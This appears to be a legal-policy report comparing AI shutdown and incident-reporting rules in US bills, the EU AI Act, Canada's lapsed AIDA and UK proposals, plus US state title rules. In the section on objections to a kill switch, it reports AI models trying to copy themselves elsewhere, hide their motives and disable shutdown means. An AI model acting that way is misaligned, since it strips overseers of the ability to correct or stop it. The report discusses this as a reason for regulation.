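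Officials could abuse a shutdown power, for example to punish a company that had criticized the president or to help its competitor. Kennedy's bill avoids this by leaving the decision to companies. Lieu argues that the government needs "clear authority and process". The June episode lends his argument some support, because the government was able to disrupt a company's business anyway, under a law not written for that purpose. His bill would at least require a finding that an incident had occurred, a report to Congress and a chance to go to court.

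The bill would add to the government's existing powers without limiting them, so the Commerce Department could still use export controls whenever the new test was too strict to meet. The Secretary would also decide the company's first appeal. Congress could reduce the risk of abuse by making each order expire after a week or two unless a judge extended it.

A shutdown order could also cause harm by disrupting critical infrastructure. The agency must consider this risk when writing its rules, but the bill does not expressly require the Secretary to consider it again before issuing an order, when the danger would be most immediate. A court might treat the risk as part of proportionality, but adding a sentence that explicitly requires the Secretary to consider it would remove the doubt.

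The hardest objection to answer is that a switch may not work on the models that most need to be shut down. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* notes that AI models have already been caught trying to copy themselves elsewhere, hide their motives and disable the means of switching them off. H.R. 9917 treats interference with a shutdown as an incident, so the Secretary could issue another order, but that would not help if the model had already defeated the first. The company also could not recall copies that thieves or the model itself had placed on other people's computers.

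Lieu cites the same danger in support of the bill, arguing that systems that might "resist human intervention" need a reliable off switch before they get out of control. That is a better reason to require a shutdown capability early and test it often than to create a power that begins only after an incident. California's proposed cap on recursive self-improvement would let the state act earlier, but officials would have to judge the risk before seeing the harm.

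### Wording most open to narrowing

The changes that weakened earlier bills suggest which phrases in these proposals might also be weakened. The California phrases come from the governor's summary, and lawmakers may choose different ones.

| Proposal | Current wording | Change that would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| H.R. 9917 | "maintain a technical capability" | Require a plan instead, as Montana did |
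| H.R. 9917 | "loss-of-control scenario" | Count only those that cause death or injury, as in SB 53 |
| H.R. 9917 | "other structured testing" | Extend the exclusion to all use inside the company |
| H.R. 9917 | "covered entity" | Raise the revenue threshold |
| AI Emergency Button Act | "advanced" AI model | Set a threshold that few or no models meet |
| California recommendations | "verified" protocols | Delete "verified", so that an untested document is enough |
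| California recommendations | "in an emergency" | Define an emergency as one that has already caused mass casualties |

CISA could narrow H.R. 9917, the AI Kill Switch Act, without further action by Congress by raising the revenue threshold in one of its yearly updates. The change would appear in the agency's rules but not in the bill's text, so someone who read only the bill could believe that it still covered companies CISA had excluded.

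## Stop, report and audit duties in the European Union, Canada and the United Kingdom

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) requires some AI systems to have a stop button. The Act entered into force in August 2024, about six months before Montana's legislature received SB 212, but companies do not have to comply with the stop-button rule until December 2027. The rule applies to AI systems used for certain purposes, not to frontier models as such. Canada's government proposed powers to order audits and to end the use of an AI system, but its bill died in January 2025. British ministers rejected an emergency shutdown power in September 2026.

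### The stop button in Article 14

Article 14 of the AI Act concerns human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. Some are safety components of products that EU safety law regulates, such as elevators and medical devices. Others serve purposes the act lists, including hiring, credit scoring, policing and the supply of water, gas and electricity.

| Version | What the person overseeing the system must be able to do |
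|---|---|
| Commission proposal, April 2021 | Intervene, or interrupt the system through a "stop" button or similar procedure |
| European Parliament's position, June 2023 | The same, with the system halting in a safe state, unless intervention would increase the risks or harm performance |
| Adopted act, June 2024 | The same, with the system halting in a safe state and no exception |

The clause became stricter as the bill became law. The 2021 proposal did not specify what should happen after someone pressed the button. The adopted wording, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires a procedure that lets the system "come to a halt in a safe state". It also omits the European Parliament's exception, which providers could have used to avoid the rule because interrupting a system nearly always harms its performance. Algolia's *Article 14*, a copy of an intermediate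 draft, already has the safe-state wording without the exception. It says "intervene on" where the act says "intervene in", so negotiators had apparently settled the substance before the final edit.

The duty falls on the provider, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market. In the water plant example used earlier for Montana's law, the vendor of the AI that controls chlorine would have to give the plant's staff a way to interrupt it. A safe state might mean holding the last safe dose until an operator takes over, not just cutting the power.

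The vendor could dispute whether the act covers its system. For water supply, the act covers only "safety components". It defines these to include any component whose failure endangers people's health, which fits chlorine dosing. But an explanatory paragraph at the start of the act describes safety components of infrastructure as ones the infrastructure doesn't need to function, which fits chlorine dosing much less well.

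Providers have some freedom in how they comply, because the stop function is required only "as appropriate and proportionate". A company selling software that ranks job applicants could plausibly argue that closing the program is a sufficient stop procedure. For most of the listed uses, the provider also certifies its own compliance, so nobody outside the company might test the stop function until after an accident.

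The act also requires a company that uses a high-risk system to suspend it if the company has reason to think that the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. Montana's introduced bill required operators to be able to disable the AI but had no express rule on when they must do so.

Article 14 does not give any authority the power to order a shutdown, and no official can declare an emergency and order AI systems to stop. Other articles give officials narrower powers drawn from product-safety law. A national authority that evaluates a system and finds that it breaks the rules can order the provider to correct, withdraw or recall it. The act's definition of a recall includes "disabling the use" of a system that customers already have, so a recall could amount to a shutdown of that one product. For general-purpose models, the European Commission may request that a provider restrict,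 withdraw or recall a model, and it can fine a provider that does not comply.

### Reporting harm and near misses

The reporting rule for high-risk systems, now Article 73, no longer covers near misses. The 2021 proposal defined a serious incident as one that led, "might have led" or might lead to certain harms, including death, serious damage to health and serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The adopted definition added breaches of fundamental-rights law to these harms but covers only incidents that lead to harm.

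Suppose the water plant's AI starts adding too much chlorine and an operator stops it before any water leaves the plant. The provider would probably have had to report this under the 2021 proposal, but does not have to under the adopted act. The change came from the Council, which represents national governments and had removed the near-miss wording from its version in December 2022. The European Parliament had wanted to keep it. It is therefore clearer than in California who narrowed the reporting trigger, but no clearer whether companies had asked the governments to do so.

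The European Parliament also wanted a 72-hour deadline. The adopted act keeps the Commission's general limit of 15 days and adds shorter ones for the worst events:

| Event | Latest report after the provider becomes aware |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Other serious incidents | 15 days |

A provider may send an incomplete report first and a full one later. After reporting, it must investigate, and it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later evaluation of the causes. SB 53 has no comparable duty to preserve evidence.

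Article 55 covers the largest general-purpose models, which the act presumes to pose "systemic risk" if they took more than 10^25 computing operations to train, a tenth of California's threshold. The 2021 proposal had no rules for these models, but their providers must now report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay", with no fixed number of days. The definition of a serious incident still requires harm and refers to an AI "system", so it does not clearly cover a model that escapes from a laboratory and hurts nobody.

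The general-purpose AI code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, fills some of this gap. Companies that sign it agree to report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days, including when a model copies its own weights out of the company. OpenAI has signed, so it might have owed the AI Office a report about the July break-in at Hugging Face, although California officials said SB 53 did not require one. OpenAI could have argued that an unreleased prototype fell outside its commitments.

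### Outside evaluation in the code of practice

Article 55 requires providers to evaluate their largest models but lets them do all the testing themselves. The European Parliament's 2023 text had listed evaluation "with the involvement of independent experts" as one suitable method for what it called foundation models. The adopted article does not mention outside experts, which left the code to address who should evaluate the models.

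The code's drafts kept outside evaluation but defined more exactly when a company could skip it. The first draft, from November 2024, called for independent experts to test a model before release. The third, from March 2025, made outside testing a separate numbered commitment but exempted models that a company could show to be sufficiently safe. The final code moved the requirement to an appendix, but it still applies to signatories. A company can skip outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already gone through the process, or if it cannot find qualified evaluators after a real search, such as a public call lasting 20 business days.

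The second exception addresses the same shortage of auditors that industry groups cited in California. It seems better than dropping the requirement, because the company has to look for an evaluator each time. As more firms enter the field, the company will have a harder time claiming that none was available. But the company decides who counts as qualified, and an evaluator who needs three months' notice is of little use to a company releasing a model in six weeks.

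Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined. A company that does not sign must still comply with Article 55 but can propose another way of doing so. The act also gives the Commission an audit-like power to evaluate a general-purpose model, either itself or through independent experts it appoints, and to demand access to the model.

### What the digital omnibus postponed

The AI Act's high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026. An amending law that delayed them, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on July 27, according to Cooley. *Artificial Intelligence*, a notice of the Council's final approval on the website of the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives the new dates. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the delay covers chapter III, sections 1 to 3, of the Act, including Article 14, which is in section 2.

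| Rule | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| Stop button, listed uses | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| Stop button, AI built into regulated products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| Incident reports, high-risk systems | August 2, 2026 | Formally unchanged, but see below |
| Incident reports and evaluation, largest models | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged |

Article 73 is in a different chapter, so the delay does not formally cover incident reports. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in chapter III, section 1, and until they apply, the reporting duty probably applies to no system. The omnibus therefore seems to have also postponed the high-risk reporting duty, without changing its date.

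The delay may also permanently exempt some systems from the stop-button rule. As adopted in 2024, the AI Act exempted most high-risk systems already on the market on the start date unless their makers later changed the design significantly. The Commission's omnibus proposal moved that cutoff along with the start date. Under the proposal, a hiring system first sold without a stop procedure in November 2027 might never need one, even though the same system launched a month later would have to include it.

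The delay was largely for practical reasons. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, EU lawmakers wanted companies to have the necessary technical standards and guidelines before the requirements took effect. California's business groups made the same argument about audits, but it is more persuasive here because standards bodies were already working on the standards. The Commission had proposed tying the start date partly to the standards' readiness, but lawmakers chose fixed dates, so late standards will not automatically cause another delay.

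The omnibus relaxed some parts of the law and strengthened others. It expanded the AI Office's enforcement role, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), and added bans on AI-generated sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. The Slovenian regulator AKOS lists December 2, 2026 as the start date for the bans.

### Canada's powers to audit a company and stop a system

Canada's government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as part of a larger bill, C-27. According to the law firm Blakes, the act would have let the minister responsible for industry order a company to hand over records, audit itself or hire an independent auditor, and then carry out the measures in the audit report. The minister would first have needed reasonable grounds to believe that the company might be breaking the rules, according to a House of Commons speech published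 on openparliament.ca. The yearly audits in the US bills would have applied to every large developer, whether or not it was suspected of breaking the rules.

The minister could also have ordered a company to stop using or offering a "high-impact" system if the minister had reasonable grounds to believe that its use created a serious risk of imminent harm. This power would have applied before anyone was hurt, unlike most of the incident triggers in SB 53. But the bill did not require companies to build a way to stop their systems. Its definition of harm, reproduced in Deeth Williams Wall's *Proposed Amendments to Part 3 of Bill C-27* (2023), covered only injury, property damage and economic loss suffered by individuals.

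According to BLG (2022), another law firm, the clause would have required companies to notify the minister if a high-impact system caused or was likely to cause material harm. Including likely harm would have covered some near misses that the EU's adopted definition leaves out.

Nobody could tell which systems these powers covered, and this was their main weakness. Scassa, in *Regulating AI in Canada*, pointed out that the bill left even the definition of "high-impact" to later regulations, and that the minister who oversaw the AI industry also had to support it. Barry Sookman, a privacy lawyer, told a parliamentary committee in November 2023 that the bill was "an affront to Parliament" because it gave the minister so much power, according to Tech Newsday's *Proposed Canadian AI law ‘fundamentally flawed,’ Parliament told* (2023).

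In a letter to the committee that month, the Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry (2023) proposed amendments that would list the high-impact uses in a schedule to the bill. Parliament could have seen the first list before its final vote, although the government could have changed it later by regulation. The plain text of Deeth Williams Wall's marked-up version has lost its strike marks, so the old and new definitions run together: a high-impact system is one "that meets of which at least one of the intended uses" falls within a class. The text of Montana's bill has also lost its strike marks.

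At least one lobby group seems to have been working from an old version of the bill. In March 2024 the Canadian Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked the government to remove the words "another technique" from the definition of an AI system. Its suggested replacement is identical to the definition Fasken (2023) had already quoted from the minister's amendments.

The House of Commons approved Bill C-27 in principle in April 2023, with a separate vote on the AI part, but never held a final vote. The bill was still in committee when the prime minister ended the parliamentary session on January 6, 2025, and it lapsed with other unfinished government bills. The end of a session is weak evidence of whether lawmakers objected to the audit or shutdown powers. The objections to the bill may have slowed it enough to leave it unfinished, but disputes over its privacy provisions also slowed it.

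### Britain's "last-resort" powers

In the United Kingdom, members of both chambers tried to add a shutdown power to a cybersecurity bill. Alex Sobel, a Labour member of the House of Commons, proposed it as New Clause 12. Sobel's *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026) lists 11 cosponsors from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru, plus one independent.

The clause would have allowed regulations giving a senior minister, the Secretary of State, power to order the shutdown of data centers or AI systems in an emergency. The minister would have needed reasonable grounds to believe three things:

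- Someone or something had compromised the security or operation of an important computer network.
- An AI system had caused the problem or contributed to it.
- The problem posed a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale disruption of essential services or severe harm to human life.

The power would have applied before a catastrophe happened, but not to a dangerous model that had not yet affected any network. The clause also required more preparation than H.R. 9917, the pending US bill. Any regulations had to require data center operators to install the necessary equipment and hold regular emergency exercises. But the clause said that regulations "may" create the power, so a government that disliked it could have chosen not to make them.

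The Commons debated the proposal on June 16 (Hansard, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026) but did not add it to the bill. The government had a comfortable majority. A different clause, on digital sovereignty, lost by 255 votes to 77 that day, according to Vaz in *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*.

Lord Clement-Jones and Baroness Kidron then proposed a revised version in the House of Lords. It appears in an August 21 list of amendments to the UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026).

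| | Commons version | Lords version |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems covered | Those "used or deployed by a data centre" | Those "deployed on a substantial scale" |
| Who must prepare for an order | Data center operators | Data center operators and AI providers |
| Penalty for failing to prepare | An offense, with no penalty stated | Up to two years in prison, a fine or both |

The Lords version closed a gap by covering AI companies directly, but its new penalty subsection led to an incorrect cross-reference. The duty to give a company written notice now refers to powers "under subsection (6)", which sets the prison terms, but the emergency powers are in subsection (7). California's SB 1047 contained a similar error.

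Kidron also proposed "red lines", which would have barred AI products from the British market until the government's AI Security Institute had confirmed that they could not, among other things, evade shutdown. This requirement for approval before release would have been stricter than any audit clause in the US bills. It would also have been very hard to satisfy, because testing cannot prove that a model lacks an ability. It applied only to AI products classed as "relevant digital services", and Kidron had proposed another amendment to find out whether that term included chatbots.

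### Why ministers refused

On September 11, the Cabinet Office said that the UK "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack*). The government argued that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would achieve little if the model remained available or developers built similar ones elsewhere, according to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026).

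This is a strong argument against relying on a British switch to stop an attack launched from abroad. It is weaker if a British hospital network depends on a model that has started to malfunction. Cutting off British users would then protect patients wherever the model runs, but only if the hospitals could manage without it. The government's cybersecurity agency seems to accept the value of a local switch. CIR Magazine's *NCSC* reports that the agency advises organizations using AI agents to be able to "pull the plug" quickly. That advice is voluntary and leaves the decision to the organization.

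The government was more receptive to reporting and testing. On October 12, the AI minister Kanishka Narayan said in a statement, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), that the government was considering how companies could identify and report near misses, and how the bill could address loss of control. A week later, the government proposed its own amendment on AI incidents, leaving the details to later regulations, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

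Baroness Neville-Jones, by contrast, had proposed narrowing the bill's definition of an incident from an event "capable of having" an adverse effect to one "likely to have" such an effect. This would have excluded many of the near misses Narayan wanted to learn from.

Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, objected that the government's clause would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and penalize those that refused. Smith also complained that the government had introduced the clause so late that Parliament would have only one real chance to examine it, on October 26. That complaint is fair, particularly because the clause leaves so much to later regulations. Smith also worried that companies might delay releasing models in Britain, which has no comparable developer of its own.

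### Do stop duties survive better in product law?

The EU's experience suggests that a stop duty is more likely to survive negotiations when it is a design rule for specified uses than when it targets the most capable models. The AI Act's stop-button requirement for high-risk uses became stricter during negotiations. The European Parliament's 2023 text would also have required foundation models to have an appropriate level of "corrigibility", meaning roughly that people can correct them, but the adopted rules for general-purpose models require neither this nor a stop button.

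A plausible reason for the difference is that the maker of a single-purpose system can usually work out how to stop it safely, while the developer of a general-purpose model may not know whether its customers use it for homework or hospital records. EU law has also long required emergency stops on many machines.

Montana is the main counterexample. Its clause covered AI in specified infrastructure but did not get past its first committee. In California, SB 1047's duty covered frontier models, and the bill still passed both chambers before the governor vetoed it. The British proposal is a poor test because ministers rejected a power for the state to shut systems down, which raises different objections from a rule about how companies build them. Canada's bill lapsed, possibly for reasons unrelated to its shutdown power.

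Article 14's flexible wording may explain its survival at least as well as its focus on products does. A provider has to supply a stop function only where that is "appropriate and proportionate", usually checks its own compliance, and has until the end of 2027 to prepare. Companies had less reason to fight this duty than one with firm requirements, an outside auditor and an early deadline.

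## What state constitutions require of a bill's title

Most US state constitutions regulate how a bill's title relates to its text. These rules rarely offer a remedy when lawmakers remove a shutdown duty from a bill but leave it in the title. They were written to stop lawmakers from hiding provisions in a bill, which is nearly the opposite of naming a provision in the title that the bill no longer contains.

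### Rules against hidden provisions

State constitutions generally use two rules to keep unrelated matters out of a bill. A single-subject rule confines a bill to one subject, and a title rule requires the title to express that subject. The Hawaii State Legislature's notes on its version give the usual reasons, which are to inform the public, to prevent surprise or fraud, and to prevent logrolling, in which lawmakers combine unrelated proposals so that each gains votes it could not win alone. Two Roman consuls secured a law with the same purpose in 98 BCE, against "stuffed" statutes that packed unrelated matters together, according to the National Law Review.

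The U.S. Constitution sets no requirements for a bill's title, so Congress could delete every shutdown provision from the pending AI Kill Switch Act and pass the rest under the same name.

*Montana Constitution, Article V* (Montana Legislature, 2005) requires each bill to contain "only one subject, clearly expressed in its title" (section 11(3)). If an act covers a subject missing from the title, "only so much of the act not so expressed is void". *California Constitution* (Justia) has a very similar rule in Article IV, section 9: "A statute shall embrace but one subject, which shall be expressed in its ..." There too, "only the part not expressed is void".

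New York's title rule covers only a "private or local bill", meaning one about particular people or places (50 Constitutions, *Private or local bills to embrace only one subject, expressed in title*). Wisconsin has the same limit. Illinois once required titles to express a bill's subject, but its 1970 constitution dropped that requirement and kept only the single-subject rule.

| State | Bills covered | Must the title express the subject? | Effect on the AI bills |
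|---|---|---|---|
| Montana | Most bills | Yes, "clearly" | Applies to SB 212 |
| California | All statutes | Yes | Applies to SB 53, and would have applied to SB 1047 |
| New York | Private or local bills | Yes, for those bills | None, because the RAISE Act is a general law |
| Illinois | Most bills | No | SB 315 needed only to keep to one subject |

### Which title the rule governs

These clauses govern the enacting title, the one on the bill when lawmakers vote. The Montana Supreme Court's *Netzer, Krautter & Brown, P.C. v. State of Montana* (2025) concerned a 2021 law against discrimination based on vaccination status. The trial judge at first declined to consider the title, reasoning that the law did not appear under it in the state code. The Supreme Court told the judge to consider it.

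The rule applies only to the enacting title, not to a bill's other labels. Short titles and section headings are inside the act, so the enacting title has to cover them. A bill caption is outside the bill. An early Illinois decision similarly held that a title someone gives a law after its passage is not part of the law.

The terms can be confusing because lawyers use them inconsistently. For example, in *Petition for Original Jurisdiction and Declaratory Judgment*, Montana's governor, Gianforte (2026), called the words "generally revising tax laws" a bill's "short title", although they came from its enacting title.

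Montana's constitution therefore does not regulate SB 212's outdated caption.

### When a title promises too much

Courts enforce a title rule by voiding text that the title doesn't cover, so if the title is broader than the text, there is nothing to void. According to an early South Dakota decision, the rule was meant to keep lawmakers from putting something into a law that its title did not indicate, not to keep them from making the title broader than the law. An Indiana court likewise said that the rule was designed only for titles narrower than the act. Neither statement deals specifically with a title that still mentions a duty deleted from the bill, but the same reasoning applies.

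If Montana's committee had forgotten to correct SB 212's enacting title, a law requiring only a written policy would have passed under the words "requiring shutdown capabilities". A resident might then have sued, arguing that the title was misleading. That argument would have had some support, because the Montana Supreme Court said in *Netzer* that a misleading title can invalidate a law even when the title and text are related.

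But in the cases the court cited, each act did something its title did not mention. In 1911, the court rejected the title "An act to provide for nonpartisan nominations for judicial offices" because the act also banned partisan nominations. In 1971, it struck down an act that regulated both dredge and sluice mining but mentioned only dredge mining in its title.

To fit that pattern, the resident would have to argue that the written policy was the hidden provision. The state would reply that a policy for managing AI risks is closely related to shutdown, and would probably win. If the resident won, the court would void the policy requirement but couldn't restore the sentence that a committee deleted, so operators would have no duty under that section.

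A title can also be so broad that it identifies no subject, and readers cannot tell what the bill contains. The California Supreme Court rejected "fiscal affairs" as a title in a dispute over legislation connected with the state's 1984 budget. Oregon's highest court rejected "Relating to the activities regulated by state government", according to Capitol Weekly. SB 1047's title, which described the bill as "relating to artificial intelligence", was probably specific enough, but it would have fitted the bill equally well without the shutdown duty.

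Even a successful challenge may remove very little of a law. In 2024, Minnesota lawmakers added eight other large bills to a 40-page tax bill on the last night of their session, producing a law of more than 1,400 pages. A gun owners' group challenged one provision, a ban on binary triggers, which fire a second shot when the shooter releases the trigger. The judge suggested that the whole law should be struck down but followed precedent and removed only that provision, according to FOX 9's *Judge questions legality of 2024 tax omnibus bill in binary trigger ruling*. He warned that people and businesses would have to bring hundreds of lawsuits to challenge the rest.

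### How strictly Montana courts apply the rule

Montana courts rarely reject a title merely because it is incomplete. In *Netzer*, the court said it presumes that a law is constitutional and requires a challenger to prove otherwise beyond a reasonable doubt. It also said it will not void a law just because lawmakers could have chosen a better title, and that it accepts provisions that are "germane" (closely related) to the title.

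The vaccination law shows how generous this approach is. Its title referred to discrimination based on vaccination status, but one subsection also barred anyone from requiring vaccines that were still in safety trials or had only emergency authorization. The trial judge voided that subsection because the title did not mention it. The Supreme Court restored it, concluding that the legislature had given the bill "a fair, if imperfect, title".

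The court is stricter when a title goes into detail, because readers may take the details as a complete list. SB 212's enacting title specifically mentions the written policy but opens with "generally revising laws related to technology", so the state could argue for a generous reading. The constitution exempts bills "for the codification and general revision of the laws" from the rule, but that opening probably wouldn't qualify SB 212 for the exemption. In a dispute over another Montana law, SB 458, the state argued that a general revision was enough for the exemption, while the plaintiffs argued that a bill also had to codify the law. The judge ruled for the plaintiffs in the *Opinion & Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment on Count I*.

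#### A county missing from the title

The 1925 decision *State Ex Rel. Foot v. Burr* shows what the Montana Supreme Court considers a seriously misleading title. The act's title announced changes to the boundaries of Fergus and Judith Basin counties, but the new boundaries took in all of a third county, Petroleum, which the title did not mention. The court struck down the act because a reader without detailed local knowledge could not have learned this from the title.

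The test is whether a bill's title would give an ordinary, reasonably inquiring reader fair notice. Someone challenging a law therefore does not have to prove that a particular legislator missed a change it made. Proof that many people misunderstood the law would also not be enough to void it if the title was fair.

#### SB 319 and the 17-minute meeting

Montana's SB 319 began in 2021 as a bill on joint fundraising by political committees. After both chambers had passed versions of it, leaders appointed a free conference committee, which can revise a whole bill. According to the Montana Supreme Court's *Forward Montana v. The State of Montana* (2024), the committee met for 17 minutes, two days before the session ended, and took no public comment. It ignored the disputed amendments and added four new sections, some nearly identical to parts of a bill the House had rejected 12 days earlier.

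One new section of the campaign finance bill restricted political activity, such as voter registration drives, in college residence halls, dining halls and athletic facilities. Another required judges to step aside from some cases involving campaign donors. The advocacy group Forward Montana and others sued over both sections. A district judge permanently blocked them in February 2022, and the state did not appeal. The rest of the bill survived, according to the Montana Legislature's *2021 Litigation Tracker* (2024).

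The committee had updated the enacting title to mention both additions, but they were still invalid. The bill now had more than one subject, and the additions broke a separate rule, in section 11(1), that lawmakers may not amend a bill so heavily "as to change its original purpose".

When the case reached the Supreme Court, the only question left was who should pay the plaintiffs' lawyers. According to the court's *Synopsis of the Case* (2024), the justices ruled 5 to 2 that the state should. The majority called SB 319 "an obviously unlawful Bill adopted through willful disregard of constitutional obligations". Justice Jim Rice dissented, partly because the attorney general had promptly given up the case after losing. The plaintiffs were seeking $105,119, and the Supreme Court left the amount to the district judge.

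#### Could someone challenge SB 212 on its original purpose?

The original-purpose rule concerns changes to the bill itself, so it looks more promising than the title rule for someone who objects to a deletion, though a recent Montana case suggests that it allows large changes. SB 542 of 2025 began as a freeze on property values for tax purposes. A House committee replaced the freeze with new tax rates and a rebate. The enacting title still opened with the words "generally revising tax laws".

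Two Republican senators and a former legislator sued, arguing that lawmakers had saved a failing bill on tax rates by moving its contents into SB 542 (Daily Inter Lake, 2026). Gianforte replied that the purpose had always been property tax relief and that courts should respect the sponsor's choice of a broad title. He asked the Montana Supreme Court to take the case directly, but it refused (Szpaller, *Montana SupCo denies governor's request to take up property tax case*). A Gallatin County judge has since upheld the law (Ambarian, 2026, *Judge upholds Montana property tax law, but more legal battles ahead*).

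SB 212 changed less because its main part, the limits on government restrictions, survived the committee's amendment, so an original-purpose challenge would probably fail. Section 11(6), which FindLaw reproduces, allows such challenges only within two years of a law's effective date. SB 212 took effect when the governor signed it in April 2025, so the period for challenging it ends in April 2027.

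In Ohio, lawmakers can cure a breach of the state's single-subject rule by later amending the law in a separate bill. In August 2026, the Ohio Supreme Court (2026) unanimously upheld two laws that limited how health care providers could seek business from victims of crimes and accidents. Both had first passed as part of a budget bill, allegedly in breach of the rule. The court upheld them because lawmakers had since amended them in separate bills.

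### Whether a court will look behind the final text

The judge in the SB 319 case could compare the bill before and after the committee meeting. Some courts refuse to do this under the enrolled-bill rule, which treats the final text signed by the presiding officers as conclusive proof that the legislature passed it properly. The U.S. Supreme Court adopted this approach for acts of Congress in 1892. The rule keeps courts out of a legislature's internal business and lets people rely on a published law without searching old legislative journals for mistakes. But it also means lawmakers can break procedural rules without any court correcting them.

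Other states allow more scrutiny, and some let judges consult the legislature's official journals. Kentucky's highest court abandoned the strict rule in 1980 and now presumes that a signed bill is valid unless strong evidence shows otherwise.

The enrolled-bill rule seldom prevents a challenge to a title, because the enrolled bill contains both the title and the text. It is a bigger obstacle to complaints about late amendments, as a 2025 Illinois case illustrates. A floor amendment had replaced the entire text of a bill called "An Act Concerning Civil Law". Forty-seven lawmakers sued, arguing that the new text had not received the three readings the constitution requires and that the title was too vague to tell them what the bill contained. The court dismissed the suit, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Circuit Court Rejects Illinois Lawmakers' Challenge to Senate Bill 328's Expansion*.

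Under the Illinois constitution, the leaders of both chambers certify that a bill has met the procedural requirements, and the state's courts have long treated that certificate as conclusive. The state's AI safety law began as a placeholder with a vague title, "An Act concerning business", before an amendment supplied its contents. The certificate would be an obstacle for anyone who challenged the law on that basis.

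### What a misled citizen can do

The title rule would not help someone living below an AI-controlled dam in Montana who assumed from SB 212's caption that the operator must be able to turn the AI off. The law requires only a written policy, and the rule offers no help because the enacting title was accurate.

A damages suit against the state would probably fail too. Montana law protects government bodies from damages claims over legislative acts, as the Montana Supreme Court explained in *Forward Montana*. Leaving an outdated line on a website may not be a legislative act, but the resident would still have to show that the state had a duty to keep the line current and that the error caused a loss. The court's willingness to award lawyers' fees helps only people with a winning claim.

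The resident could ask legislative staff to correct the caption, or ask a lawmaker to propose a real shutdown duty in the 2027 session. If the AI later caused a flood, the resident could sue the operator for ordinary negligence. The lack of a way to return the dam to human control might be good evidence of carelessness, whatever SB 212 requires.

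## How courts use titles and deleted wording to interpret a law

Most lawsuits about a statute concern what it means, not whether it is valid. After an accident at an AI-controlled water plant, for example, a resident might argue that Montana's SB 212 required the operator to be able to switch the AI off, citing the bill's caption, which mentions shutdowns. The judge would have to decide how much weight to give the caption and what to infer from the committee's decision to delete the shutdown clause.

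### When the text is clear

US courts use a title to help explain unclear words but not to override clear ones. They usually cite the U.S. Supreme Court's *Brotherhood of R. R. Trainmen v. Baltimore & O. R. Co* (1947). A union wanted to join a lawsuit over whose crews would move livestock cars in Chicago. Federal law let employees' representatives intervene in "any proceeding arising under this Act". The railroads argued that this right did not extend to lawsuits, because the section's heading mentioned only the procedures of the Interstate Commerce Commission, the agency that regulated them. At least ten of the section's twelve paragraphs did deal with the agency.

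The Court sided with the union. It explained that a heading is shorthand for a section's general subject, and that drafters cannot fit every provision of a long section into a heading. A heading therefore "cannot limit the plain meaning of the text".

In *Pennsylvania Dept. of Corrections v. Yeskey* (1998), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the same rule to a prisoner. Ronald Yeskey was serving at least 18 months and could have won parole after six by completing a boot camp, but Pennsylvania refused to admit him because of his history of high blood pressure. The state argued that the Americans with Disabilities Act did not protect prisoners, partly because the relevant part of the act was titled "Public Services". But that part covered "any department" or agency of a state, which plainly includes a prison system, so the Court disregarded the title. The Court also considered it irrelevant whether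 Congress had been thinking of prisons.

Judges can disagree about whether a text is clear. In *Campbell v. Allied Van Lines Inc*, a federal appeals court refused to let the heading "Dispute settlement program for household goods carriers" change what it saw as the plain language of one subsection. Other courts had used the same heading to support a different reading.

### Titles that helped settle a doubt

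When a law's wording is unclear, its title can affect how a court rules. Chief Justice John Marshall wrote in 1805 that a mind struggling to discover what lawmakers meant "seizes everything from which aid can be derived", including the title.

In *Almendarez-Torres v. United States* (1998), the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide whether a subsection created a new crime or only allowed a longer sentence for an existing one. Hugo Almendarez-Torres had returned to the United States without permission after being deported. The basic maximum sentence was two years in prison, but the subsection allowed up to 20 for someone deported after an aggravated felony conviction. If the subsection defined a separate crime, prosecutors should have included his earlier convictions in the indictment, and his 85-month sentence exceeded the two-year maximum.

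Congress had added the subsection under the title "Criminal penalties for reentry of certain deported aliens". The Court treated the word "penalties" as one sign that the subsection dealt only with sentencing. It also concluded that the title was not the result of "careless, or mistaken, drafting", because the legislative history likewise mentioned only new penalties. Someone relying on an outdated title would have trouble showing that it was not a drafting mistake.

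In *Dubin v. United States* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court considered the meaning of the words "uses" and "in relation to". David Dubin had overstated an employee's qualifications in a bill to Medicaid, the public health insurance program, which led to a total reimbursement of $338. Because the bill included a patient's identification number, prosecutors also charged him with aggravated identity theft, which carries a mandatory two years in prison.

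The Court found that neither phrase had a clear meaning on its own. Under the government's reading, a waiter who served flank steak but charged a customer's card for filet mignon would be an identity thief. The section's title, "Aggravated identity theft", supported a narrower reading, in which misusing someone's identity must be central to the crime. The title was unusually good evidence because it described a single short provision and matched the verbs in the text. According to SCOTUSblog, the Court began with the disputed words and turned to the title as part of their context.

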